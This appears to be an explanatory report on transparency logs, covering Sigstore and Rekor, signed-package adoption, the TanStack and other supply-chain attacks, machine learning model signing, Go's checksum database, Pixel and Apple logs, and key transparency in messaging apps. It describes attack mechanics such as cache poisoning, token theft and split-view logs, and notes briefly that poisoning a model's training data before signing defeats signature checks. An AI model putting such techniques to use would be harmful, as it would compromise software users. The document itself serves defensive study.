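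### Rekor v2

Sigstore released a second version of Rekor in October 2025. The new version is a tiled log, and each year's entries go into a new log with its own address. It accepts only two types of entry, one for signed files and one for signed statements, and drops nine older types that few people used. It adds submissions to the tree in batches and replies only after they are added, so signing takes a few seconds longer.

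Rekor v2 no longer supplies timestamps, so signing programs get them from a separate service. It also drops the old search function, which worked only on a best-effort basis. Sigstore plans to replace it with an index whose results can be proved complete. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* announced a copy of the public log in Google's BigQuery database, which is much easier to search, but users must trust that the copy is complete.

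NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* lists "integrated witnessing" among the new log's features, and Sigstore's *Releases* shows that the software gained support for witnessing in version 2.0.1, in November 2025. Neither source shows that independent witnesses are cosigning the public log. Most signatures still go into the first version of Rekor, which Sigstore has kept as the default although its developers now only maintain it. For those signatures, users rely largely on the log operator not to create a split view.

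### How many packages have signatures

According to Sigstore, Homebrew, a package manager used mainly on Macs, adopted its signed statements in May 2024. PyPI, the Python registry, followed in November 2024 and Maven Central in January 2025. Santos-Grueiro measured how many projects had used them by September and October 2026:

| Registry | Language | Use of Sigstore signatures in the sample |
|---|---|---|
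| npm | JavaScript | 43% of packages |
| PyPI | Python | 40% of packages |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 5.9% of releases |
| Maven Central | Java | 0.1% of releases |
| crates.io | Rust | None found |

The shares for npm and PyPI count any package with at least one signed release, so they are not directly comparable with the rows below. They also overstate use across each registry, because the sample covers only packages with at least four releases since April 2024 and part of it favours projects that publish often, many of them automatically. Where the sample separates popular packages from random ones, 51.4% of the popular npm packages had Sigstore provenance, compared with 25.9% of the random ones.

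Companies have been more cautious about the log than about the signatures. Six of the practitioners in Kalu and colleagues' study reported problems with Rekor, mostly that a public log can expose details of a company's internal software, or that their systems had no internet connection. One said they had to be "careful who it's transparent to". A company can run its own copy of Sigstore, but only two of the interviewees had managed to do so. A private log also has no outside readers, so the company would have to do all the monitoring itself.

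### Attacks that leave no entry

Registries still accept packages without Sigstore signatures, so an attacker with a maintainer's password can publish a release that is not logged in Rekor, and a maintainer monitoring the log will not see it. On 31 March 2026 an attacker used the hijacked npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, to publish two malicious versions without provenance. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 such attacks since 2018, which produced 41 malicious releases, and concluded that none of the releases had a Sigstore signature.

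Chrome solved the equivalent problem for certificates by rejecting unlogged ones. The closest counterpart for packages is an optional setting that pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, introduced in November 2025. It blocks any release that has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Chrome can require SCTs from every site, but pnpm's setting only works for packages whose earlier releases had such evidence, and most packages that attackers have targeted had none. In Santos-Grueiro's larger count of 1,654 attacked npm packages, 17.5% had earlier evidence, and about half of those were attacked in two large campaigns.

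The pnpm setting flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it with the access they already had. In 13 cases, adding provenance from a repository of their own would have been enough, because pnpm checks that provenance exists but not which repository it names.

The setting also blocks legitimate releases. With pnpm 10, the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages failed to install. A single release of semver, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the failures. Santos-Grueiro found 994 public projects that used the setting but had made an exception for that release.

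Waiting was more effective. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41. This works only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait.

### Do maintainers watch their own identities?

A maintainer can use identity monitoring to look for misuse of a project's identity, as a domain owner looks for forged certificates. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the security company's work on rekor-monitor, a program that does this. The program checks that no existing log entries have been changed or removed, and searches new entries for identities the maintainer has chosen. If a package appears under the project's name when nobody has made a release, it notifies the maintainer. Anyone with a GitHub repository can run rekor-monitor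 there as a ready-made workflow.

Nobody seems to have measured how many maintainers monitor Rekor, but the available evidence suggests that few do. Trail of Bits was still preparing the monitoring program for production use in December 2025, and a service that would email maintainers was only a possible next step. Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners, of whom eight used Rekor, three of them only in a trial. One mentioned the effort of monitoring it. In Red Hat's commercial version of Sigstore, monitoring is off by default.

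A monitor that matches the whole identity would be hard to use because many projects sign from a tag, a label for one version of the code. The tag is part of the identity, so the identity changes with every release. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert whenever a package's signing identity changes, and it raised one for 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced this to 13.9%, but the rule then cannot distinguish the release lines that some projects keep on separate branches.

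Even with a well-tuned monitor, the maintainer still has to decide whether a signature was legitimate. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) recommends comparing each event with internal records, which is how Cloudflare made its certificate alerts useful. The paper also suggests revoking a compromised key, but a keyless signature leaves no key to revoke. Instead, the project has to secure the account or workflow used to sign, and then persuade the registry to remove the package.

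### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Its packages had provenance, and its workflow published them using GitHub's tokens, without an npm password. The attackers could still have hijacked the npm accounts of its seven maintainers, but they took over the build instead. The times below come from TanStack's account of the attack, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*.

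| Time on 11 May 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:11 | The attacker adds malicious code to a proposed change, and a TanStack workflow that measures package size runs it |
| 11:29 | The workflow saves altered files in a cache, a store of downloads that later builds reuse |
| 11:31 | The attacker empties the proposed change and closes it, but the cache remains |
| 19:15 | A maintainer accepts an unrelated fix, which starts the release workflow and loads the cache |
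| 19:20 | The first malicious versions appear on npm |
| 19:26 | The second set appears, making 84 versions of 42 packages |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher publishes an analysis and alerts npm |
| About 21:00 | TanStack confirms the full list and begins marking the versions as unsafe |

During the release, the malicious code read GitHub's token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed.

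*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) explains that the malware also used the token to obtain certificates from Fulcio and record its signatures in Rekor. The provenance contained the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a user who followed Sigstore's advice to check for the expected identity would have accepted the packages.

The malware stole passwords and keys from machines that installed it, and used them to infect other projects. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attack on the software company affected only its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' systems.

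The log did not help find the malware. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, says its AI package scanner detected the malware, and the researcher's public analysis described suspicious contents in the packages. TanStack wrote that it had "No internal alerting" and learned of the attack from others.

An identity monitor would have notified TanStack of the new signatures, but the notice might not have alarmed anyone. The maintainers had just accepted two fixes, and each started the release workflow, so they had reason to expect new packages. However, both runs had failed, which was suspicious. SLSA (2026), a project that publishes a scale for grading the security of software builds, argues that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. The provenance contained the web address of the run, so a program could have looked up the result.

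SLSA estimates that an alert could have cut the exposure by hours, but it would have saved less time than that, because outsiders reported the malware about 30 minutes after the first versions appeared. Much of the later delay came from waiting for npm's staff, since npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. The malware also happened to break the tests, and TanStack acknowledged that an attacker whose code did not break them could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

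Kurmi said the packages met Level 3 of SLSA's scale, but SLSA disagreed. npm's provenance meets Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires the service to stop one build from altering another's cache and to keep its signing credentials out of reach of the code it builds. A service with those protections would have blocked this attack. SLSA says its scale does not cover unsafe workflow settings such as the one that first let the attacker in.

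### Other signed malware

Projects other than TanStack have been attacked in a similar way. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's hijacked GitHub account on 1 June 2026 to push malicious code without review. Red Hat's own workflows then published at least 32 npm packages with valid provenance. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own approved workflows.

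SLSA suggests two more checks. Users could require signed evidence that somebody reviewed the source code, to guard against attacks like the one on Red Hat. Independent parties could also rebuild packages from the published source. If a build is reproducible, a clean rebuild produces exactly the same file, so a poisoned build would not match. Outsiders can already check the USB armory's firmware this way. But rebuilding would not expose malicious code that an attacker put into the source itself, as happened at Red Hat.

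### Signing a machine learning model

Sigstore's method has spread to machine learning models, which add a difficulty because each model usually consists of many files. The largest contain its weights, the numbers that training produces. Others hold the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. An attacker who can change any of these files may be able to change how the model behaves.

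OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, publishes a format that covers all of these files with one signature:

1. The signer's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file.

A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the manifest's signature against the expected identity. If an attacker replaces a weight file, the signature is still valid, but the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also updates the hash in the manifest to match, the signature fails. The same format can cover datasets.

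A model can be signed without being logged. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the program that implements the format, signers can use Sigstore, an ordinary certificate or their own key. Signing goes through Rekor automatically only with Sigstore. A company that signs with its own key and no log is in the same position as PhoneCo was originally.

### Which models have signatures

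In *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore announced version 1.0 of the model-signing program, a joint effort with NVIDIA, OpenSSF and the AI security company HiddenLayer. According to Sigstore, the signing of models in NGC, NVIDIA's catalogue, began in July 2025. HiddenLayer reported that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, was also adopting the format.

There appears to be no published count of models signed this way. The only available figure is for signed commits, which are recorded changes to a repository with a signature showing who made them. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found that 132 of them (0.21%) had signed commits. Only two organisations verified by Hugging Face had such a repository. The study predates the OpenSSF format, so it shows how rare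 signing was before a convenient tool existed, and gives little idea of the current share.

If commits are not signed, anyone who can change a repository can make the change look like another person's work. The TanStack attacker did this on GitHub, attributing the malicious commit to "claude", with a made-up email address meant to suggest Anthropic's AI model.

### What a model's signature leaves open

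A signature shows that a model's files are the ones the signer approved. By itself, it doesn't show what data the model was trained on, how it behaves or whether it is safe. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists the poisoning of models and datasets among the attacks that signing helps to prevent, but this is true only of changes made after signing. If someone had added harmful examples to the training data earlier, the developer would sign the resulting model as usual, and every user's signature check would succeed.

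Other signed statements can supply some of this information. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by the developer ralphbean, lists provenance, which describes how the model was built, and an inventory of its training datasets and any existing model it builds on. Both can use the same Sigstore file format as the model's signature.

Signed statements about a model are still the developer's own claims. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, could prove that a developer had signed a statement that a model's training data contained no medical records. An outsider would need the data to show that the statement was false. A developer could publish the dataset with a signed manifest, so that everyone examined the same files, but others would still have to trust that the model was trained on those files and no others. They could test this by repeating the training, but that costs far more than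 rebuilding a software package and may not produce identical weights even if the developer was honest.

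## Logs for software and firmware updates

A software maker, or a thief who has its key, can send one person a special update while everyone else gets the normal one, as in the PhoneCo example. A log of software releases can expose the special update, but only if somebody compares the update with the log. The build tool for the Go programming language does this automatically, while owners of Google's Pixel phones have to connect the phone to a computer and check by hand.

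### One victim, one special update

Sigsum's design document gives a 2016 FBI request to Apple as an example of the attack. The FBI wanted Apple to write and sign software that would help it unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino gunmen, and Apple resisted in court. The signature would have been genuine, because Apple itself would have signed the software.

A checksum published next to the download doesn't protect users from a server that gives some of them a different file, because, as Transparency.dev points out, the server can also give them a checksum that matches it. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and a log entry "a certificate of intent". A file can have a valid signature even if the company never meant to release it, for example because it is an internal development build or was signed by an insider or a thief.

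Google and Apple run logs that leave the comparison to different parties:

| Log | Who checks that the software is in the log | What happens if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | The go command, Go's build tool, when a project adds or upgrades a package | The build stops |
| Pixel system software | An owner with a computer | The computer prints "FAILURE", and the phone keeps working |
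| Google's Android apps and system modules | An owner or researcher with a computer | The computer reports the mismatch, and the app keeps working |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute, servers that handle AI requests from Apple devices | The user's device, before it sends a request | The device does not send its data to that server |

### How the go command checks a package

Go programmers build on modules, packages of source code that other people publish. Each project's go.sum file lists the hashes of the module versions it uses. If a later download differs from the first, the go command detects the change. Originally it had nothing to compare the first download with, so it accepted whatever arrived and recorded the hash.

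Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed a transparency log to serve as a single go.sum file for all public modules. Google's Go team runs the log, and the go command has used it by default since version 1.13. The proposal defines a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets. Module authors therefore need no signing keys and cannot change a version after its release.

Suppose that a developer adds version 1.5.2 of the module rsc.io/quote to a project:

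1. The go command downloads the code and looks for that version in go.sum. If it is there, the command compares the hashes and does not contact the database.
2. Otherwise it asks the database, which returns the entry, its position in the log and a signed checkpoint. If the version is new to the database, the database first downloads the code itself and adds an entry.
3. The command fetches the tiles it needs and verifies that the entry is in the log that the checkpoint describes.
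4. It verifies that this checkpoint is consistent with the latest one stored on the developer's computer.
5. It compares the hash in the entry with the hash of the code it downloaded. If they match, it adds the hash to go.sum.

The go command stops the build if any check fails. It stores its latest checkpoint outside the download cache, so clearing the cache does not erase evidence of an inconsistent log. The command verifies the log's proofs itself, whereas browsers accept a log's promise to include a certificate. This is practical because the command needs the database only when a project's dependencies change.

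The build also stops if the database does not respond. Otherwise an attacker could block the connection and pass off any code as genuine, much as attackers in 2011 could block a browser's revocation check. The drawback is that companies have to list their private modules as exceptions. If a developer forgets, the build fails with an error, but only after sending the private module's name to Google's server.

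A company that wants to avoid such leaks can download the whole database and search its own copy. Cox and Valsorda estimated the database's size at roughly 600 megabytes, based on about three million module versions at 200 bytes each. Even 100 million versions would take up only 20 gigabytes.

### When a module's hash changes

Suppose an attacker takes over the server that holds the code for rsc.io/quote. If the attacker alters version 1.5.2, which is already in the log, new users get an error instead of the altered code. The attacker could instead release version 1.5.3 and send malicious code only to the victim. But the database downloads its own copy, which is clean, so the victim's hash does not match. To pass the check, the attacker has to give the database the malicious code too. Everyone who asks for version 1.5.3 then gets the same code, so the attack is no longer targeted.

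An attacker who also controls the database could create a split view, but would then have to recognise the victim on every later visit and keep showing the false version. Tiles make the victim harder to recognise. A server that computes consistency proofs learns the size of the log each client last saw. It could show the victim only logs of even size and everyone else only logs of odd size, then use the size to identify the victim. A request for a complete tile does not reveal that size.

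Developers can also reach the database through a proxy, a server that another organisation runs to pass on modules and database entries. The attacker would then have to identify the victim behind the proxy or compromise the proxy as well.

*The Go Blog* hoped that outsiders would audit the log and compare checkpoints. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* does this. Developers can upload the latest checkpoint from their computers and receive an assessment. But they have to think of doing so, and the same weakness ended gossip among browsers.

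### What the database has caught and missed

There is no well-known case in which the database exposed a targeted attack, which may mean that it deters attackers or that few have tried. Developers sometimes run into mismatched hashes, and the go command prints "SECURITY ERROR" and warns that somebody may have replaced the code or intercepted the download. Chubin (2021), in *go.sum security error*, reported getting this message when he built a project with an older version of Go. He deleted the offending line from go.sum, had the tool write a new one and tried again. This is fairly safe if the database is in use, because the command checks the new hash against the log. If a developer has switched the database off, the command records the hash of whatever code arrives without checking it.

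In 2026 Go's developers fixed a flaw in the check, CVE-2026-42501. The go command stopped if the database failed to respond, but not if the database returned a successful response with no entry for the module. According to Positive Technologies' *Google · Go · CVE-2026-42501*, the command treated the module as verified in the second case, so a malicious proxy could supply altered code.

The flaw also affected Go's own tools. The go command can download a different version of them through the proxy and run it, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-42501*, so an attacker could have replaced the program that does the checking. Corrected versions refuse to run altered tools, even those already on the computer. Altered modules are harder to remove because a false hash may still be in go.sum, which the command trusts. Positive Technologies advises developers who used an untrusted proxy to delete go.sum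 and rebuild it.

### Pixel phones and Google's apps

Google's Pixel log covers the system software of the Pixel 6 and later models. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, each entry contains a name that identifies the build and a hash of the data that the phone uses to verify its software at startup.

To check a phone, the owner installs several developer tools on a computer, connects the phone, reads the two values from it and runs a program that looks for them in the log. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* treats the consistency check as optional because third parties perform it continually. Both values come from the phone being checked, so a thoroughly altered system could report a genuine system's values. Google provides a longer procedure for owners who want more certainty.

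Phones could check automatically that their system software is in a log. A readme for Android's startup software, in a copy published by Unplugged, describes a tool that attaches an inclusion proof to the system software so that the phone can check the proof when it starts or updates. Google's instructions to Pixel owners do not mention this tool.

In May 2026 Google extended its logging to its own Android apps and to Mainline modules, parts of the operating system that it updates separately. Google says that if one of its apps released after 1 May 2026 is missing from the log, Google did not intend to release it. Checking an app by hand can be tedious because it may consist of several files. In the example on Google's verification page, Google Play Services has 11, and the phone's owner should check each one. Google also supplies a script that checks every app on the phone.

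Google describes one-off versions as "detectable", but an ordinary victim has no reason to connect the phone to a computer and run the script. The log is more useful to investigators. If a researcher examines a suspected victim's phone and finds a recent app with Google's signature but no log entry, that points to a stolen key, an insider or a leaked test version. Without the log, the valid signature would suggest that the app was genuine.

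That inference depends on how well Google separates signing from logging. In Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* (2026), Google engineer Billy Lau says that no single person has the access needed to publish a file without triggering verification. Someone who controlled both signing and logging could also attempt a split view. Google plans to connect the new logs to a public network of witnesses but had not done so when it published its instructions. It is also working to open the programme to other developers.

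### Apple's cloud servers

Apple's log covers software that users never install. An iPhone can send an AI request that is too demanding for the phone to Private Cloud Compute, where the server has to decrypt the request to process it. The user therefore needs to know what software the server is running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the procedure:

1. Apple adds hashes of each software release to a public log.
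2. A server proves to the phone which software it is running, with a statement signed by its security chip. This is called attestation.
3. The phone compares the hashes in that statement with the log.
4. If they match a logged release, the phone encrypts its request so that only a small group of such servers can read it.

If a phone finds no match, it does not encrypt the request for that server, so the server cannot read it. The system also makes it hard to send a particular person's requests to a compromised server. Requests do not identify the sender, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, so the equipment that distributes requests cannot tell whose they are.

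Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related software updates come out earlier. Until then, a phone may send data to a server whose software outsiders cannot examine. Researchers can run a published release on a Mac, test it with demonstration models and check that the log is consistent.

The check also depends on the phone's software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* names the program that performs it, privatecloudcomputed, and Apple has published the program's source code. But the log lists what runs on the servers, so a targeted update that removed the check from one person's phone would not appear in it.

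In 2026 Apple began running some requests on Google's servers, which use NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an additional append-only record of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system. If a component could leak user data when compromised, the proof of what it is running must rely on chips or keys from at least two independent vendors. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer trial.

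### Sigsum's 128-byte entries

The Go database covers only Go modules, and Google's Android logs and Apple's log cover only those companies' own software. Sigsum is a log that any developer can use. According to Möller, a Sigsum developer, an entry holds only three values:

| Value | Size | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | 32 bytes | What somebody signed |
| Hash of the public key | 32 bytes | Whose key signed it |
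| Signature | 64 bytes | That the key's holder signed that checksum |

An entry has no file, product name or version number. Leaving these out protects the log operator, who cannot delete anything, from people who submit illegal or offensive material. Submitters could put a short message in the checksum if they chose its bytes, so the log computes the checksum by hashing what they send. The log stores a hash of the key instead of the key so that nobody finds an unknown key there and trusts it by mistake. To limit spam, submitters must show that they control a domain name.

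A developer signs a release's checksum and sends it to the log, then waits until the log has added it and enough witnesses have cosigned a checkpoint that covers it. In an early version of the design, the expected wait was one to ten minutes. Unlike Certificate Transparency logs, Sigsum logs don't issue promises to add an entry later, so Sigsum does not suit certificates that a CA must issue at once, but a software release can usually wait. The developer then distributes the proof with the file, and the user's software checks both without contacting the log. Existing proofs remain valid even if the log later shuts down.

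The design document defines the system as secure if a monitor can discover every signed checksum that a user would accept. If somebody misused a developer's key, the developer would see an unfamiliar checksum in the log but might not have the file.

### The same file for everyone

Even a perfectly checked log shows only that everyone received the same file. If the maker adds a hidden function to every copy, the log will contain a valid entry for it. Google tells Pixel owners that an image in the log has also passed its security audits, but they have to trust Google on this because the entry contains only a name and a hash.

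Outsiders who rebuild a program from its source can spot code that somebody inserted during the build, as at TanStack, but only if the build is reproducible. Normally, two people who compile the same source get slightly different files, because the tools may insert the time or folder names, or arrange the parts in a different order. To make a build reproducible, developers remove these differences and specify the exact tools.

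Reproducible builds also need a log, because without one a volunteer might rebuild the public version and find a perfect match while a victim runs a different version. If the victim's device accepts only logged files, that version has to appear in the log, and the volunteer will fail to reproduce it.

The logs differ in how much such a volunteer can inspect. Go modules consist of source code, so the hash covers text that a programmer can read. Apple publishes the finished software for its servers but only part of the source, so researchers have to work out much of its behaviour from machine code. Google's entry for an app gives a hash, a name and a version number, and nobody can rebuild the app from these.

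Source code also helps people understand changes. *Transparency has value*, by deeglaze, gives the example of a component that moves from version 1.0 to 1.1 while its security version number stays the same. Users cannot tell from the numbers what changed, but an expert could find out from the source.

Someone still has to examine the logged software, and Apple offers rewards for finding security flaws. It pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's code on its AI servers with any permissions the attacker chooses, and up to $100,000 for a way to run software that the attestation does not cover.

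## Key transparency in encrypted messaging

WhatsApp, iMessage, Messenger and Signal each keep a tamper-evident record of their users' encryption keys, so that nobody who controls the server can secretly hand out a false one. This practice, called key transparency, grew out of Certificate Transparency, but the user's own phone does the monitoring, because it already stores its owner's keys.

### How a server could read encrypted messages

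A messaging app with end-to-end encryption creates a pair of keys on the user's phone. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the company's directory, where other people's apps look it up. Only the private key can decrypt messages encrypted with the public key, so the company cannot read the messages it delivers.

This protection fails if the directory gives out the wrong key. Suppose that Bob wants to write to Alice and an attacker controls the server:

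1. Bob's app asks the directory for Alice's key, and the server returns one that the attacker created.
2. Bob's app encrypts the message with that key and sends it.
3. The attacker decrypts the message, reads it, encrypts it again with Alice's real key and passes it on.
4. Alice's app decrypts it as usual, and neither of them notices anything.

The attacker could be an intruder, an employee, or the company operating the service, under pressure from a government. The draft standard *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) calls the attack extremely easy for an operator, because the messages already pass through its servers. The attack is harder for anyone else. At Signal, an outsider would have to get past the security of major cloud providers, according to *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026).

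Messaging apps have long let users verify each other's keys manually. WhatsApp and Signal compute a long number from both people's keys, which the two can compare in person or over a call. Meta (2023) calculates that a group of 100 people would need 4,950 comparisons, and more whenever somebody changes phones. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker (2016), several studies found manual checks cumbersome and error-prone for the vast majority of users. In TechFinitive's *Signal adds automatic key verification to help prevent Person-in-the-Middle attacks*, Adam Boynton of the software company Jamf says that "hardly anyone ever used" Signal's numbers.

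### A map that hides its users

A public list like the certificate logs would expose everybody's phone number, and finding one person's entries would mean downloading all of it. Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015), in *CONIKS*, replaced the list with a map, in which each user has exactly one position. The map is a Merkle tree, and a string of bits called the user's index determines the position. In this example with four users, each left branch adds a 0 and each right branch adds a 1:

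```
               root
             /      \
           0          1
         /   \        Dan
       00     01
     Alice   /   \
          010     011
          Bob     Carol
```

Alice's index begins with 00, so her entry can only be at the end of that branch. To prove that it is there, the server sends the two hashes beside the entry's path, for 01 and 1. The server can also prove that someone has no entry. If Erin's index begins with 1, the server shows that Dan's entry is the only one in that branch. These proofs are about as short as those of an ordinary log of the same size.

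WhatsApp and Apple compute the index with a verifiable random function (VRF), because if it were a plain hash of the phone number, an outsider could hash every possible number and learn from the proofs who uses the service. Only the holder of a private key can compute a VRF. The output looks random but is always the same for the same input, and it comes with a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. The server therefore cannot give Alice a second position, and outsiders cannot work out which position is hers. CONIKS originally used a simpler function for the same purpose.

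The entry contains a commitment, which is a hash of the user's key data mixed with a random value. Nobody can test a guess about the contents without that value. The commitment also solves the problem that ordinary logs have with deleting private data. If Alice deletes her account, the operator can erase the key and the random value but keep the hash, so the tree remains valid and nobody can recover the key data from the entry.

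The operator gathers new keys and publishes a new version of the map at intervals called epochs. It signs each version's root hash together with a hash of the previous checkpoint. As in any log, an operator that showed users conflicting versions of the map would have to keep up this split view permanently to avoid detection.

### One lookup and one self-check

When Bob's app looks up Alice, it follows these steps:

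1. It sends her phone number to the server.
2. The server returns her public key, her index with the VRF's proof, the random value, the hashes beside the path and the latest checkpoint.
3. The app checks the VRF's proof, which establishes where Alice's entry has to be.
4. It recomputes the commitment from the key and the random value, then combines the result with the other hashes up to the root.
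5. It checks that this root is the one in the checkpoint, and that the operator has signed it. Some systems also require the signatures of outside auditors.

Bob's app now knows that the key is in the map but not that it belongs to Alice. Her phone checks that separately:

1. It looks up Alice's own number and verifies the answer as Bob's app did.
2. It compares the keys in the entry with those on her devices.
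3. It checks that the new checkpoint continues the history it saw last time.
4. If it finds a key that it doesn't recognise, it warns her.

Melara and colleagues calculated that a phone would download about 17.6 kilobytes a day to check its user's key, even if the service had billions of users. Certificate monitors have to read far more because a domain's certificates can appear anywhere in a log, whereas the phone can look up its user's key at a known position.

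An attacker might add a false key and restore the real one before Alice's phone checks again. A CONIKS phone that has been offline therefore checks the epochs it missed. WhatsApp (2023) gives each version of a key its own position in the map, so a replaced key leaves a record. Under what McMillion's draft calls contact monitoring, Bob's app also has to check. If it accepts a very recent entry, it must later confirm that nobody removed the entry before Alice's phone could have seen it.

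### From a prototype to billions of keys

CONIKS was a research prototype. Its server could add 1,000 entries to a directory of 10 million users in 2.6 seconds, and Melara and colleagues expected messaging providers to audit one another. WhatsApp announced the first large deployment in April 2023, drawing on CONIKS and two later designs, SEEMless and Parakeet. Three other services followed:

| Service | Announced | New version of the map | Outside auditors |
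|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | April 2023 | Every 5 minutes | Cloudflare, since 2024 |
| iMessage | October 2023 | Usually within minutes of a change | None at launch |
| Messenger | November 2025 | About every 2 minutes | Cloudflare |
| Signal | August 2026 | After each change | Cloudflare and Trail of Bits |

WhatsApp had tens of thousands of key changes a minute in 2023. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports hundreds of thousands of new keys in each version of Messenger's map, because every device has its own key. That is well over 100 million a day. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* reports more than two billion log entries a week, about as many as the largest certificate logs had received in four years.

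The services differ most in how they prevent split views. Apple uses gossip, which browsers never adopted. A small percentage of iMessages carry a hash of the log inside their encrypted part, and the recipient's app checks that the hash is consistent with the log it has seen. Gossip is easier for messaging apps than for browsers because the apps already send each other data that the server cannot read. Apple acknowledged that only outside auditors could detect some other faults. It started with an internal auditor and promised details of public auditing in 2024, but does not appear to have named an outside auditor since.

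According to Trail of Bits (2026), which wrote its own auditing program and is not paid for the work, the Signal app requires signatures from three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits. Each auditor promises to sign only one history, so the auditors also serve as witnesses. Signatures may lag by up to seven days, so a malicious server could maintain a split view for a week before the app showed a warning. To maintain it for longer, the server would need the help of all three auditors. But if any one auditor stopped signing for more than a week, users would see warnings even without an attack.

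WhatsApp's arrangement gives its users less assurance. Meunier and Galicer's *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* describes audits that check that WhatsApp has published only one map for each epoch and that each map is a valid extension of the one before. But the app, as described in a WhatsApp paper that predates the audits, checks only WhatsApp's signature. This stops an intruder without the signing key from inventing a map, but WhatsApp could still sign two different maps for the same epoch. Meunier and Galicer invite people to compare the signatures on a website or with a command-line tool, but few users are likely to do so.

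The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit* highlights the auditors' new role. Cloudflare now audits three of the four services and is the only outside auditor for two of them.

The IETF is trying to standardise these designs. McMillion's draft allows three arrangements:

- **Third-party auditing:** An outside auditor signs the log's checkpoints, as at Signal.
- **Third-party management:** An outside organisation runs most of the log, and the messaging company controls who may use it. The outside organisation then learns nearly everything that the company knows.
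- **Contact monitoring:** The company runs the log alone. Apps must compare checkpoints with one another or request them over an anonymous connection, where a dishonest server would not know which version to show.

The working group had reached consensus on the draft by April 2026, according to the IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)*. In November, McMillion and Linker (2026) were still revising the detailed rules in *Key Transparency Protocol*. By then, Signal had launched a system that follows an earlier version of those rules.

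### Who notices a false key

Few domain owners keep a reliable list of their certificates, but a phone creates its own keys and so has a list of them from the start. The Apple devices on an account also share an encrypted record of all its devices, which Apple cannot read or change. To judge an alert, Alice therefore only needs to remember whether she has recently added a device.

This automatic check covers only what is in the map. Signal's app periodically checks its owner's entry, but Yen explains that Bob has to open a screen and press a button to check Alice's. Until he does, the server could give him a false key that isn't in the map, and neither Alice's phone nor the auditors would detect it. If he had previously used her real key, Signal would tell him that her safety number had changed, but in a new conversation he would have no earlier key to compare. WhatsApp also checks a contact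 only when the user opens that contact's details. Both apps can therefore use a key without first requiring proof that it is in the map, like a phone that installs an update without first requiring proof that it was logged.

Apple closes this gap by checking when a user sends a message. But the feature is off by default, and Alice receives a warning about Bob's key only if both have switched it on. WhatsApp had a further gap in 2023, when its apps could not yet request the history of a user's own keys. They looked up the user's latest key only while checking a contact, so users who never checked a contact never checked their own key. WhatsApp planned to add the history check.

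Alice may also be unable to prove that a key change her phone detected was unauthorized. Most people need a way to replace a lost key, so CONIKS by default lets the provider change a key without a signature from the old one. The provider can then claim that Alice asked for the change. By contrast, a provider that presents a split view leaves signed proof that it did so.

### New phones and vague warnings

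When Alice buys a new phone, her entry changes just as it would in an attack. Alice can tell the difference, but Bob's app can't. Yen notes that genuine changes are by far the more common explanation. Nearly every alarm Bob receives will therefore be false, and Yen advises him to ask Alice through another channel.

CONIKS offered a strict setting in which the old key has to sign the new one. This prevents false key changes, but a user who loses the key cannot recover the username. Apple gives each account a signing key, stored in the user's encrypted iCloud Keychain, which approves new devices. The account can then add a phone without triggering a warning. Apple also required warnings to be "rare and accurate".

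Signal's warnings are harder to interpret. Trail of Bits reports that if the app finds an unexpected key in its owner's entry, it displays "Automatic Key Verification is currently unavailable for your device." The same message appears if the app cannot verify the log. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* lists a wrong date or time setting among the innocent causes and says that a missing or changing status "does not indicate a compromised chat". That is usually true, but the reassurance gives the victim of an attack a reason to ignore the only sign of it.

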